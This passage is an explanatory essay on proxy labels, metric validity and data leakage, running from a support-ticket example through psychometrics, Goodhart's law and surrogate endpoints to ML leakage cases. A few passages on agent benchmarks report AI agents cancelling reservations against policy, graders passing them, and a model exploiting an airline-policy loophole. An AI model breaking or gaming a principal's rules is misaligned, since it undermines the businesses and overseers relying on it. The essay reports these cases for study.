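# Checking training data and testing whether a metric measures the outcome that matters

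## Data integrity and metric validity in one worked example

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a pattern from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a spam filter learns from emails that people marked as spam, and a diagnostic model from scans labeled with a doctor's finding. The builders then test the model on other examples and summarize the results as a score.

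That score is meaningful only if the data has integrity and the score tracks the result people wanted from the model. Data integrity means that the data is authentic, correctly recorded, correctly labelled, free of tampering and properly separated from the test data. Either condition can hold without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

### The terms

A model learns from the examples in its training set. Its builders hold back a separate test set to see how it does on cases it has not met. Many teams also keep a validation set for tuning the model during development. The European Union's AI Act legally defines all three. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, testing data is used for "an independent evaluation" of the system. The evaluation is not independent if test examples also appear in the training set, because the model can then score well from memory, which is one form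 of what practitioners call leakage.

A label is the recorded answer attached to an example. Google's *Datasets*, a teaching page for programmers, separates direct labels, which are exactly what the model should predict, from proxy labels, which are only close to it. If a model is meant to predict who owns a bicycle, a "bicycle owner" column would be a direct label, while a subscription to a cycling magazine would be a proxy label, since some subscribers have no bicycle. More generally, the target outcome is what people want the model to achieve or predict, and a proxy is any measurable stand-in for it.

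A metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, such as the percentage of test examples on which the model's answer matches the label. A benchmark is a shared set of test tasks with a fixed metric, used to compare models. The grader is the person or program that decides whether an output is correct. A single line of code can grade yes-or-no answers. Grading is harder for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends a conversation with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome to grade is whether a reservation exists in the database.

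### A firm and its tickets

A hypothetical firm answers customers' questions by email and wants its replies to solve their problems. It also wants a model that reads a ticket (one customer's request together with a reply) and predicts whether the reply will solve the problem, so that its software can choose between drafts. The firm never recorded which problems were solved, but its ticketing system recorded closing times, so the firm settles for the label "ticket closed within 24 hours". This label is a proxy for the target outcome, which is solving the customer's problem.

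Suppose the firm now calls the customers behind 1,000 test tickets, asks whether the reply solved the problem, and treats their answers as correct.

| | Problem solved | Problem unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed within 24 hours | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Still open after 24 hours | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The 240 tickets closed without a solution came from customers who gave up, or were closed by an employee to clear the queue. In the 120 solved tickets that stayed open, the customer got a working answer, but nobody closed the ticket in time. Label and outcome agree on 560 + 80 = 640 tickets, or 64%, but that figure overstates the link between them. The problem was solved in 70% of closed tickets and 60% of open ones, so knowing that a ticket was closed barely helps predict whether the customer's problem was solved.

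The firm is choosing between two models. Model A reproduces the label perfectly, so it scores 100% on the metric and 64% on the outcome. Model B matches the label on 70% of tickets and the outcome on 80%. If the firm chooses by the metric, it will pick Model A, even though Model B is better at the job the firm has in mind.

Model B's figures follow from the table. On the 640 tickets where label and outcome agree, B is right 570 times. On the other 360, any answer that matches the label is wrong about the customer. B matches the outcome on 230 of these, which the metric counts as errors, and matches the label on 130. B therefore gets 570 + 230 = 800 tickets right when judged by the outcome and 570 + 130 = 700 when judged by the metric.

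Two other candidates are useful for comparison: a program that answers "solved" to every ticket without reading it, and an ideal model that is never wrong about the customer.

| Candidate | Score on the metric | Score on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 64% |
| "Solved" every time | 80% | 68% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% |
| Ideal model | 64% | 100% |

The metric ranks the four in the reverse of their true order. Model A has a perfect score but does worse on the outcome than a program that doesn't use the ticket at all.

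The reversal depends on these particular numbers, and a proxy that agreed with the outcome more often would be far less misleading. For a yes-or-no question, if label and outcome agree on a share *a* of cases and a model scores *m* on the metric, its score on the outcome must lie between |*a* + *m* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *m*|. With *a* at 64%, a model that scores 70% on the metric could score anywhere from 34% to 94% on the outcome. If label and outcome agreed on 96% of tickets, the range would be 66% to 74%. This makes the agreement rate worth knowing before comparing models.

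The firm's average rates understate how often the label is wrong. The closing rate is 80% and the solving rate is 68%, a gap of only 12 points, because the 120 solved but open tickets offset half of the 240 closed but unsolved ones. The label is wrong for 36% of tickets. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking and correcting proxies, separates validating the measurement of each unit from validating the estimate used for a decision. It adds that even a strongly correlated proxy can give biased estimates and misleading margins of error.

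### Faults in the data

So far, all the firm's records have been accurate, and every ticket marked as closed within 24 hours did close in that time. Bad records are a separate problem, and the same firm could easily have them. For example, a customer might send the same complaint twice. If one copy ends up in the training set and the other in the test set, the model can get the test copy right because it memorized the training copy. A clerk might also mark an open ticket as closed by mistake.

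The duplicate inflates the score. DataEval's *Data Integrity*, the documentation for a toolkit that checks image collections, gives an example in which 30% of the validation images are near-copies of training images, so the reported accuracy does not reliably indicate performance on new data. Shuffling the tickets before splitting them does not fix this, because one customer's related tickets can still end up on both sides of the split. Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018), a checklist from a university research group, recommends keeping all of one person's data on the same side. The exception is a model that will have that person's history available in real use.

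The clerk's error harms both training and testing. Suppose the reply was useless and the ticket stayed open, but the clerk recorded it as closed. In the training set, that label pushes the model towards predicting that similar useless replies will get tickets closed. In the test set, it causes a correct prediction of "still open" to be marked wrong and an incorrect prediction of "closed" to be marked right. If 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a model that predicts every true outcome correctly scores 95%, and a model that has learned the same labelling errors can score higher.

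Labelling errors in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which treats labelling as a form of measurement with its own errors, cites work by Gruber and colleagues showing that training on error-prone labels biases a model systematically even when the errors follow no pattern.

A dataset can have other faults even when every record is correct. One is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but fails where the pattern is absent. If the billing team closes its tickets fast and signs its replies in a standard way, the model may learn to recognise the signature, and its predictions will fail when the firm changes the template. Stanford DAWN calls the general problem accidentally training a "data source classifier", and suggests a quick check of whether a simple model can guess each example's source from the data alone.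 If it can do so easily, the main model may be doing the same.

An irrelevant signal is a feature that affects a score but is not part of what the score should measure. Suppose the firm drops the closing-time label and has reviewers grade replies instead, and the reviewers tend to favour long ones. A model that pads its answers would then score higher without solving more problems. Cleaning the tickets would not fix this, because the fault is in the grading.

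Like the clerk's slip, the 240 tickets that were closed but not solved teach the model the wrong lesson in training, and the test then rewards the model for learning it. An auditor who compares the labels with the ticketing system will find and correct the slip but will pass all 240 tickets, because they did close on time.

### Faults in the metric

A government audit of telephone waiting times shows that a metric can be questionable even when its data are accurate. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, publishes the average time that callers wait for an employee. In *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), the SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the monthly figures from the telephone system's records and found them accurate. The average for September 2025 was 7 minutes, but the agency counted everyone who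 accepted a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line that month waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took about 62 minutes to arrive. The waiting-time averages also exclude about 25 million calls that ended without service over the year.

The published figure showed the right trend, since all three waiting times peaked in January 2025 and had fallen a long way by September. But it would have badly misled someone deciding whether to call during a lunch break. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the quality it is said to measure. The SSA figure supports the claim "waits are getting shorter" much better than the claim "callers wait seven minutes".

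Some commercial support software uses labels similar to the invented firm's. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its customer-service chatbot, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a customer who leaves after an answer without asking for more help counts as an "assumed resolution". That includes a customer who leaves frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, which catches some failures but misses customers who give up for good. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness* describes a similar rule for chatbots built with its Copilot Studio, where some sessions that time out count as "Resolved implied". Microsoft reports these separately from "Resolved confirmed" sessions, in which the user said that the exchange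 had worked, so a firm can at least see how much of its resolution rate users never confirmed.

To find out how much such a label differs from the outcome, someone has to measure the outcome itself on at least some cases, which is not always possible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as how much crime a person has really committed, from targets that are only hard to measure in practice, such as a patient's detailed health needs. Whether a support problem was solved is the second kind, because the firm could phone a random sample of customers and ask. With 400 calls, it could estimate the 64% agreement rate to within about five percentage points.

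Firms more often rely on customers who volunteer a rating. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) used such ratings in its study of 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Dimension Labs produced the study and used its own software for the analysis. In two separate readings of each conversation, a language model assessed the customer's tone, the measure most companies use, and estimated the customer's satisfaction. In the 3,911 conversations with a rating from 1 to 5, tone correlated with the rating at 0.36 and estimated satisfaction at 0.47. Of the customers whose tone was flagged as unhappy, 29% had given a low rating, compared with 51% of those flagged by the satisfaction estimate.

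Tone is the weaker proxy, but the satisfaction estimate is not strong either. Each method missed about 70% of the low ratings. The satisfaction estimate sorted customers into happy and unhappy with 91% accuracy, but calling every customer happy would have done about as well, because about 91% of the ratings were favourable. Only about one customer in eighteen left a rating, and the rest may have felt differently.

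A benchmark for AI agents can give credit to an agent that does nothing. τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service, and its airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, because doing nothing leaves the database in the same state as a correct refusal. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues argue that a benchmark should meet two conditions. An agent should be able to succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent succeeded. The airline tasks failed the first condition, because an agent that knew nothing about airline tickets could succeed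 at some of them.

A grader can also be very consistent but wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and graded them in several ways. One grader compared the final database with the correct one. Another was a language model that read the transcript, the method companies tend to use once an agent is live and there is no answer key. The language model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded a conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check on 56.2% of conversations.

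Some of the disagreement came from polite, smooth conversations in which the agent broke the rules, such as by cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases of a forbidden change. The language model passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on the material it received, and a stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but failed most of the correct conversations. Eleven cases are too few to estimate precise rates, but they are enough to show that repeating a grader's verdict does not check its accuracy.

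The database check isn't definitive either. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task about booking a flight after finding a loophole in the airline's policy, and that the model's solution was better for the user than the one the benchmark expected. The airline might disagree, since its target outcome presumably includes following the policy as intended. Whoever writes the benchmark has to decide whose outcome it scores.

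## How psychology, economics and medicine learned to test their measures, 1955 to 1997

The support firm in the worked example could phone its customers and ask whether a reply had solved their problem. Psychologists in the 1950s could not check an anxiety test this way, because nobody can observe anxiety proneness directly and compare it with the score. They learned to judge a test by the whole pattern of its relationships with other measures. Twenty years later, economists and social scientists described how a sound measure can become unreliable once people use it to guide decisions. Medical researchers could check their substitute measures against deaths, and in 1989 a trial of heart drugs showed that a plausible substitute could be badly misleading.

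### Validity without a correct answer

The usual way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, meaning an outside result that the tester accepts as correct. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means two measures have no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect proportion. This method suits an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks only to predict how well they will work.

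Checking a test against a single result does not suit a test of a quality that no single result defines. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed such tests in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Both had sat on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity" while working out what testers should investigate before publishing a test. They used "construct" to mean an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and assume test performance reflects.

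Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a hypothetical test X, which correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. Claiming that X measures anxiety proneness takes more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

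The near-zero results matter as much as the high ones, because a theory of anxiety predicts both which relationships should appear and which should not. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. If a predicted relationship fails to appear, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the researcher needs fresh data to find out which. Cronbach and Meehl warned test developers against always blaming the theory.

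A test can also become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched what felt hot. They then found that it gave more regular results than touch, such as nearly constant melting points for a given material, and nobody now uses touch to correct its readings.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, but they showed how to put bounds on it. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity, so at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance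 on a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound is 0.60², or 36%.

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A measure can support one inference much better than another, as the Social Security Administration's average waiting time did.

### Reading a correlation table

Two measures can agree because they were collected by the same method. If the same classmates rate a student's intelligence and effort, for example, their liking for the student may push both ratings up. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) therefore treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

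In one of their examples, from a 1956 study by Mayo, peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people, and the researcher also had objective measures of both.

| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, peer rating | 0.66 | | |
| Intelligence, objective | **0.46** | 0.29 | |
| Effort, objective | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 |

The bold figures compare two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske first asked whether these figures were clearly above zero, which they called convergent validity. Both are, at 0.46 and 0.40, so a researcher who published only these two figures would appear to have validated the ratings.

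The other figures undermine that conclusion. A measure should correlate better with another measure of the same trait than with a measure that shares neither its trait nor its method. Here, peers' ratings of intelligence correlate equally, at 0.46, with the objective measures of intelligence and effort. The objective measure of effort correlates better with peers' ratings of intelligence than with their ratings of effort.

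A measure should also correlate better with the same trait measured differently than with another trait measured the same way. The peer ratings fail this test too, because they correlate with each other at 0.66. The two objective measures correlate at only 0.10, so the ratings probably reflect a halo effect, in which a favourable general impression raises every rating. These comparisons test discriminant validity. For three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske added a check that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

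A test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of social intelligence that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. In the part of his data that they reanalysed, three of the test's subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These correlations gave little sign of a separate social ability.

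Most of the data they found looked poor by these standards. In a study of mechanical and electrical knowledge, the format of the questions (words or pictures) mattered at least as much as their subject. Scores on the same subject in different formats correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, while scores on different subjects in the same format correlated at 0.63 and 0.64. Their best case was a set of personality ratings of 124 clinical psychology students by the students themselves, their teammates and staff. Even there, only 13 of 22 traits had clearly significant validity in all three pairings of raters.

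The procedure depends on using methods that really differ. Verbal and pictorial questions may both reward people who are good at multiple choice, and a table with only those two formats cannot separate that skill from knowledge. Psychologists still use and refine the approach. In an article accepted in October 2025, Marsh and colleagues propose an extended version for current research.

### Two ways for a test to miss

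Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, sorted the ways a test can fail into two threats, and a single test can have both. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out an important part of what it should measure, as a driving test held entirely in a car park would. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores are affected by something the test isn't meant to measure, such as the halo effect in peer ratings.

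Irrelevant variance can make scores too low or too high. A history exam written in difficult prose underestimates how much history poor readers know. A reading test that uses a famous passage overestimates the reading ability of pupils who already know it. Messick called the first problem construct-irrelevant difficulty and the second construct-irrelevant easiness.

Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on what the score should mean. Skill at explaining mathematics might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of what American mathematics teachers called "mathematical power", which includes communication. Messick also wanted testers to examine the social consequences of using a test. If one group does badly, they should find out whether the difference is real, which raises questions of social policy, or produced by one of the two threats, which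 means the test needs repair.

### When people steer by the measure

Cronbach and Meehl had already noted that if coaching improves a pupil's test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Donald Campbell, who had devised the correlation table with Fiske, later wrote about what happens when governments and employers reward people for a score.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws". The more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers combined the two into Campbell's law.

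Campbell's police example shows both kinds of corruption. Some jurisdictions judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could corrupt this figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. They could also raise it by offering a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell used, believed that many of those confessions were false, which would mean the target had corrupted justice as well as the statistics.

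Contractors in a Texarkana school programme were paid according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. In the Soviet Union, total weight, number of items and monetary value had all been useful summaries of factory output before planners turned them into targets. Nail factories then made the largest nails they could when judged by weight, and the smallest when judged by number.

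Campbell admitted his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant, including the US cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to study what protected them. Outsiders had helped in the school programmes, where an external evaluator exposed the coaching in Texarkana and a teachers' union kept watch over a later programme in Seattle. He thought using several imperfect indicators together might also help, though he noted that another researcher, Ridgway, doubted it.

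Goodhart's law comes from British monetary policy. Economists at the Bank of England had estimated equations for how much money people and firms would hold, and one of the economists, Price, judged them accurate enough to guide policy. In 1971 the authorities adopted a policy that let banks compete more freely. In 1974 the Bank published Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which re-examined the equations in light of what had happened since 1971.

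In a passage that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalled that the oil shock, high inflation and a property boom would have weakened many economic relationships, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside. He refers readers to the reprint of his paper, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, for the original wording.

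A measure can stop tracking an outcome even if nobody falsifies the figures. Suppose the total of one kind of bank deposit has long risen and fallen with spending, and a central bank restricts those deposits to reduce spending. Banks and their customers can switch to another kind of account that the total leaves out. The total then falls while spending continues as before. The old relationship held only because people had no reason to move their money. Robert Lucas made the related argument in 1976 that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so equations estimated under the old policy may not predict behaviour under the new one.

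The best-known wording of Campbell's and Goodhart's point comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). In *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about the auditing of British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the link with Goodhart to Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar sentence the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree, or 2:1. As more students come to expect one, the grade becomes less useful for telling them apart. An employer learns something from a 2:1 if 40% of students get one, but very little if 90% do.

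The statements by Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims, though people often treat them as one law. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, which breaks down when a policymaker tries to control one of them. Campbell's is about people under pressure, and the effect it describes is a matter of degree. Campbell also said that the activity being measured can suffer, which Goodhart did not. Strathern's is the broadest, and her example involves neither a failed forecast nor dishonesty. Even if universities marked honestly and students really improved, grades would still distinguish between students less well.

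The remedies differ too, because an outside auditor can catch a contractor who teaches the test answers but would find nothing wrong with the deposit figures or the degrees. Strathern's sentence is too strong as a literal rule, since Campbell could name an index that governments used for decisions without apparently ruining it. The sentence works better as a warning to check a measure again whenever it becomes a target. Later researchers have given Goodhart's remark several mathematical forms.

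### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong thing

In a clinical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a proxy for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates usually change sooner than the outcome does, so trials that use them can be shorter and smaller. Medicine has an advantage over personality testing in checking its proxies, because researchers can assign a treatment at random and then count strokes or deaths.

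By the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, and many doctors prescribed them to try to prevent sudden death. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test whether the drugs prevented these deaths.

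Before randomisation, each patient tried active drugs, and the investigators admitted to the main trial only those whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with that drug or take a placebo. This design gave the drugs a good chance of showing a benefit, because everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment as measured by the surrogate.

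The trial's safety monitoring board stopped the encainide and flecainide arms in April 1989. Echt and colleagues published the full counts, covering an average follow-up of ten months, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
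| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Among patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths from irregular heart rhythms. A second trial, reported in 1992, tested a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

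### Prentice's criterion

In the same year that the board stopped those arms, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), which set out what a surrogate would have to do. A trial that finds no treatment effect on the surrogate should allow researchers to conclude that there is no effect on the true outcome either. To secure this, Prentice required that the surrogate predict the outcome and that, once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment give no further information about the outcome. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, the second requirement is

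P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The death rate in each arm is an average over the surrogate's possible values:

P(*T* | *Z*) = Σ P(*T* | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*).

Under Prentice's condition, the treatment appears only in the last term, so it can change the death rate only by changing how many patients have each value of the surrogate.

A hypothetical trial shows why correlation is not enough. Each arm has 1,000 patients, and the surrogate is whether a patient has frequent premature heartbeats during treatment.

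| | Deaths with frequent beats | Deaths with few beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 50 of 500 (10%) | 20 of 500 (4%) | 70 of 1,000 (7.0%) |
| Drug | 15 of 100 (15%) | 81 of 900 (9%) | 96 of 1,000 (9.6%) |

Frequent beats predict death in both arms, and the drug cuts the number of patients who have them from 500 to 100. If the death rates had stayed at 10% and 4%, as Prentice's condition requires, the drug arm would have had 10 + 36 = 46 deaths, but it had 96. The drug adds five percentage points to the risk of death whether or not a patient has frequent beats. This causes 50 extra deaths, more than the 24 that suppressing the beats would have prevented. A doctor who looked only at the correlation between frequent beats and death would have expected the drug to save lives.

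### Why statisticians turned to many trials

Statisticians agreed that correlation was too weak a test, but many found Prentice's condition too strict to use. It requires evidence that the treatment has no remaining effect, and a trial that fails to detect one may be too small. A surrogate that carries 90% of a drug's benefit would also fail the condition, although it might be very useful. And comparing patients with the same surrogate value weakens the protection of randomisation, because the treatment may have brought different kinds of patients to that value.

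Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a less strict version in 1992. They estimated the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains by comparing the effect before and after adjusting for the surrogate. The estimate is often very imprecise, and it can fall below 0% or above 100%. In the invented trial, the drug raises deaths by 2.6 percentage points overall and by 5 points after adjustment, so the "proportion explained" is 1 − 5/2.6, or about −92%.

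Fleming and DeMets reviewed surrogates across several diseases in 1996 and explained why a surrogate that correlates convincingly with an outcome often fails to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. The disease may harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, or the treatment may have effects that the surrogate does not measure. In HIV, for example, patients with higher counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, tend to live longer. But in the Concorde trial, which reported in 1994, patients without symptoms who took zidovudine immediately had higher CD4 counts than those who waited, and their estimated three-year survival was 92%, compared with 94% in the group that waited.

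The alternative was to pool evidence across trials, as Daniels and Hughes did for CD4 counts in 1997. Each trial contributes two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. A statistician then estimates how well the first predicts the second, and how uncertain that prediction would be for a new trial. Under this test, a surrogate can be useful without being a perfect predictor. Because each effect comes from comparing whole randomised groups, the method also avoids matching patients on something the treatment has changed.

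This method also separates two questions that a correlation among patients does not distinguish: whether patients with better surrogate values live longer, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also save more lives. Only the answer to the second helps a regulator predict the effect of a new drug. Answering it requires a collection of completed trials that measured both endpoints, so the method is least useful for a new disease or an untried kind of treatment. Even a large collection may not be a reliable guide to a new drug with a toxic effect that the earlier drugs lacked.

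## Test answers in the training data, 2008 to 2026

In 2008 the medical technology company Siemens ran the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest. Contestants received data from the mammograms of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer, and had to build models that would detect cancer in a second group. Software had marked suspicious spots in each image and described each spot with 117 unexplained numbers. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) explained in *Breast Cancer Identification* that they won partly by using the patients' ID numbers.

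| Patient ID | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The pattern also held in the contest's test data. One task was to list as many patients as possible who certainly had no cancer, and a single mistake disqualified the entry. On the training data, models without the ID numbers typically put a cancer patient among the first 200 or so, while models with the ID numbers listed about 1,100 patients before including one with cancer.

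An ID number should not help a radiologist interpret a new patient's scan. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases, and the ID ranges apparently revealed which source each example came from.

Deleting the ID column would not have solved the problem, because a model could partly infer a patient's ID group from the images, and with it the likelihood of cancer. Perlich and colleagues tested this by predicting the ID group from the 117 image numbers, using only the healthy spots. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest ID range and 0.75 for the highest. They concluded that all contestants' scores were probably too high, including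 those of teams that had ignored the IDs.

*Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes another medical contest that the same team won that year. The task was to detect which hospital records belonged to patients with pneumonia, and the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the records. Patients with no other illness were left with records that listed no illness, so a blank record often meant pneumonia. The team estimated that this clue alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole model scored 0.83. A modeller can also benefit from a leak without noticing it. The winning model scored 0.88 with or without the feature the team had built to exploit the blanks, probably because the team's software for constructing features had found the clue anyway.

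*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) gave such cases a general definition. It defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that a model should not legitimately have. To prevent it, the paper recommended tracking which data would be available for each prediction, and then separating learning from predicting. One of its examples was a 2011 contest to predict links in a social network. The winners, out of 119 teams, identified many of the anonymised people in the test set, which let them look up answers instead of predicting them.

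### A near-perfect score from random numbers

Leakage can also come from doing the steps of an analysis in the wrong order. Small datasets rarely have enough examples for a separate test set, so analysts often use cross-validation. For example, they divide the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this until they have tested on each part, and average the results. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, shows how cross-validation can go wrong on data that contain nothing to learn.

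In a simulated dataset, 50 patients, 25 ill and 25 healthy, each have 5,000 gene readings. Every reading is a random number, so no model can do better than 50% error on new patients. An analyst picks the 100 readings that correlate best with illness across all 50 patients, then cross-validates a model that gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar patient in the training data. Over 50 such simulations, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

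The analyst's mistake was to choose the readings by how well they fitted all 50 patients, including those who would later serve as the test. With 50 patients, the correlation between a random reading and the diagnosis is typically about 0.14 away from zero. Among 5,000 such readings, the best 100 reach roughly 0.3 or more by luck. In the textbook's example, the chosen readings still correlated with the diagnosis at about 0.28 on average in 10 patients set aside at random. In new patients the average would be zero.

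The correct procedure is to choose the 100 readings afresh in each round, using only that round's training patients. The estimated error then returns to about 50%. Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a lecture page with a version of the same example, gives the rule that every step using the data belongs inside the cross-validation.

The textbook's one exception is that analysts may discard readings before cross-validation if they do so without looking at the diagnoses, for example by keeping the 1,000 that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this exception. Analysts don't need it if they do such steps inside the cross-validation, which takes some extra computing time.

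Published gene studies contained the same mistake. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook chapter, describes 2002 work by Ambroise and McLachlan on datasets with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation gave error rates close to zero, but the error was 15 to 20 percentage points higher on samples that the analysts kept out of the whole process. In one case, cross-validation still gave zero error after Ambroise and McLachlan scrambled the labels.

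### Eight types of leakage, and a field that had several

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Scoring a model on its own training examples |
| Preparing training and test data together | Filling in missing values across the whole dataset at once |
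| Choosing features on all the data | The 100 gene readings |
| Duplicates | One customer complaint in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| Test data from before the training data | "Forecasting" 2010 with a model trained on 2015 |
| Related training and test examples | Tissue images from one patient on both sides of the split |
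| Unrepresentative test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test of autism diagnosis |

The last type is leakage only in a loose sense, since no information passes from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a model look better than it would be on the cases that the scientific claim is about. For example, testing an X-ray model only on images from the hospital where it was trained can overstate how well it would work elsewhere, because the model may rely on signals specific to that hospital.

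Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that together reported leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. They call this count a lower bound because most of the reviewers had read the papers without checking the code. The count also doesn't give an error rate for science in general, because they searched for papers that reported such errors.

Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction is more informative. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but some had begun to report that complex machine-learning models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in their search and kept only those that predicted civil war, used a separate test set, and shared their complete code and data, which left 12.

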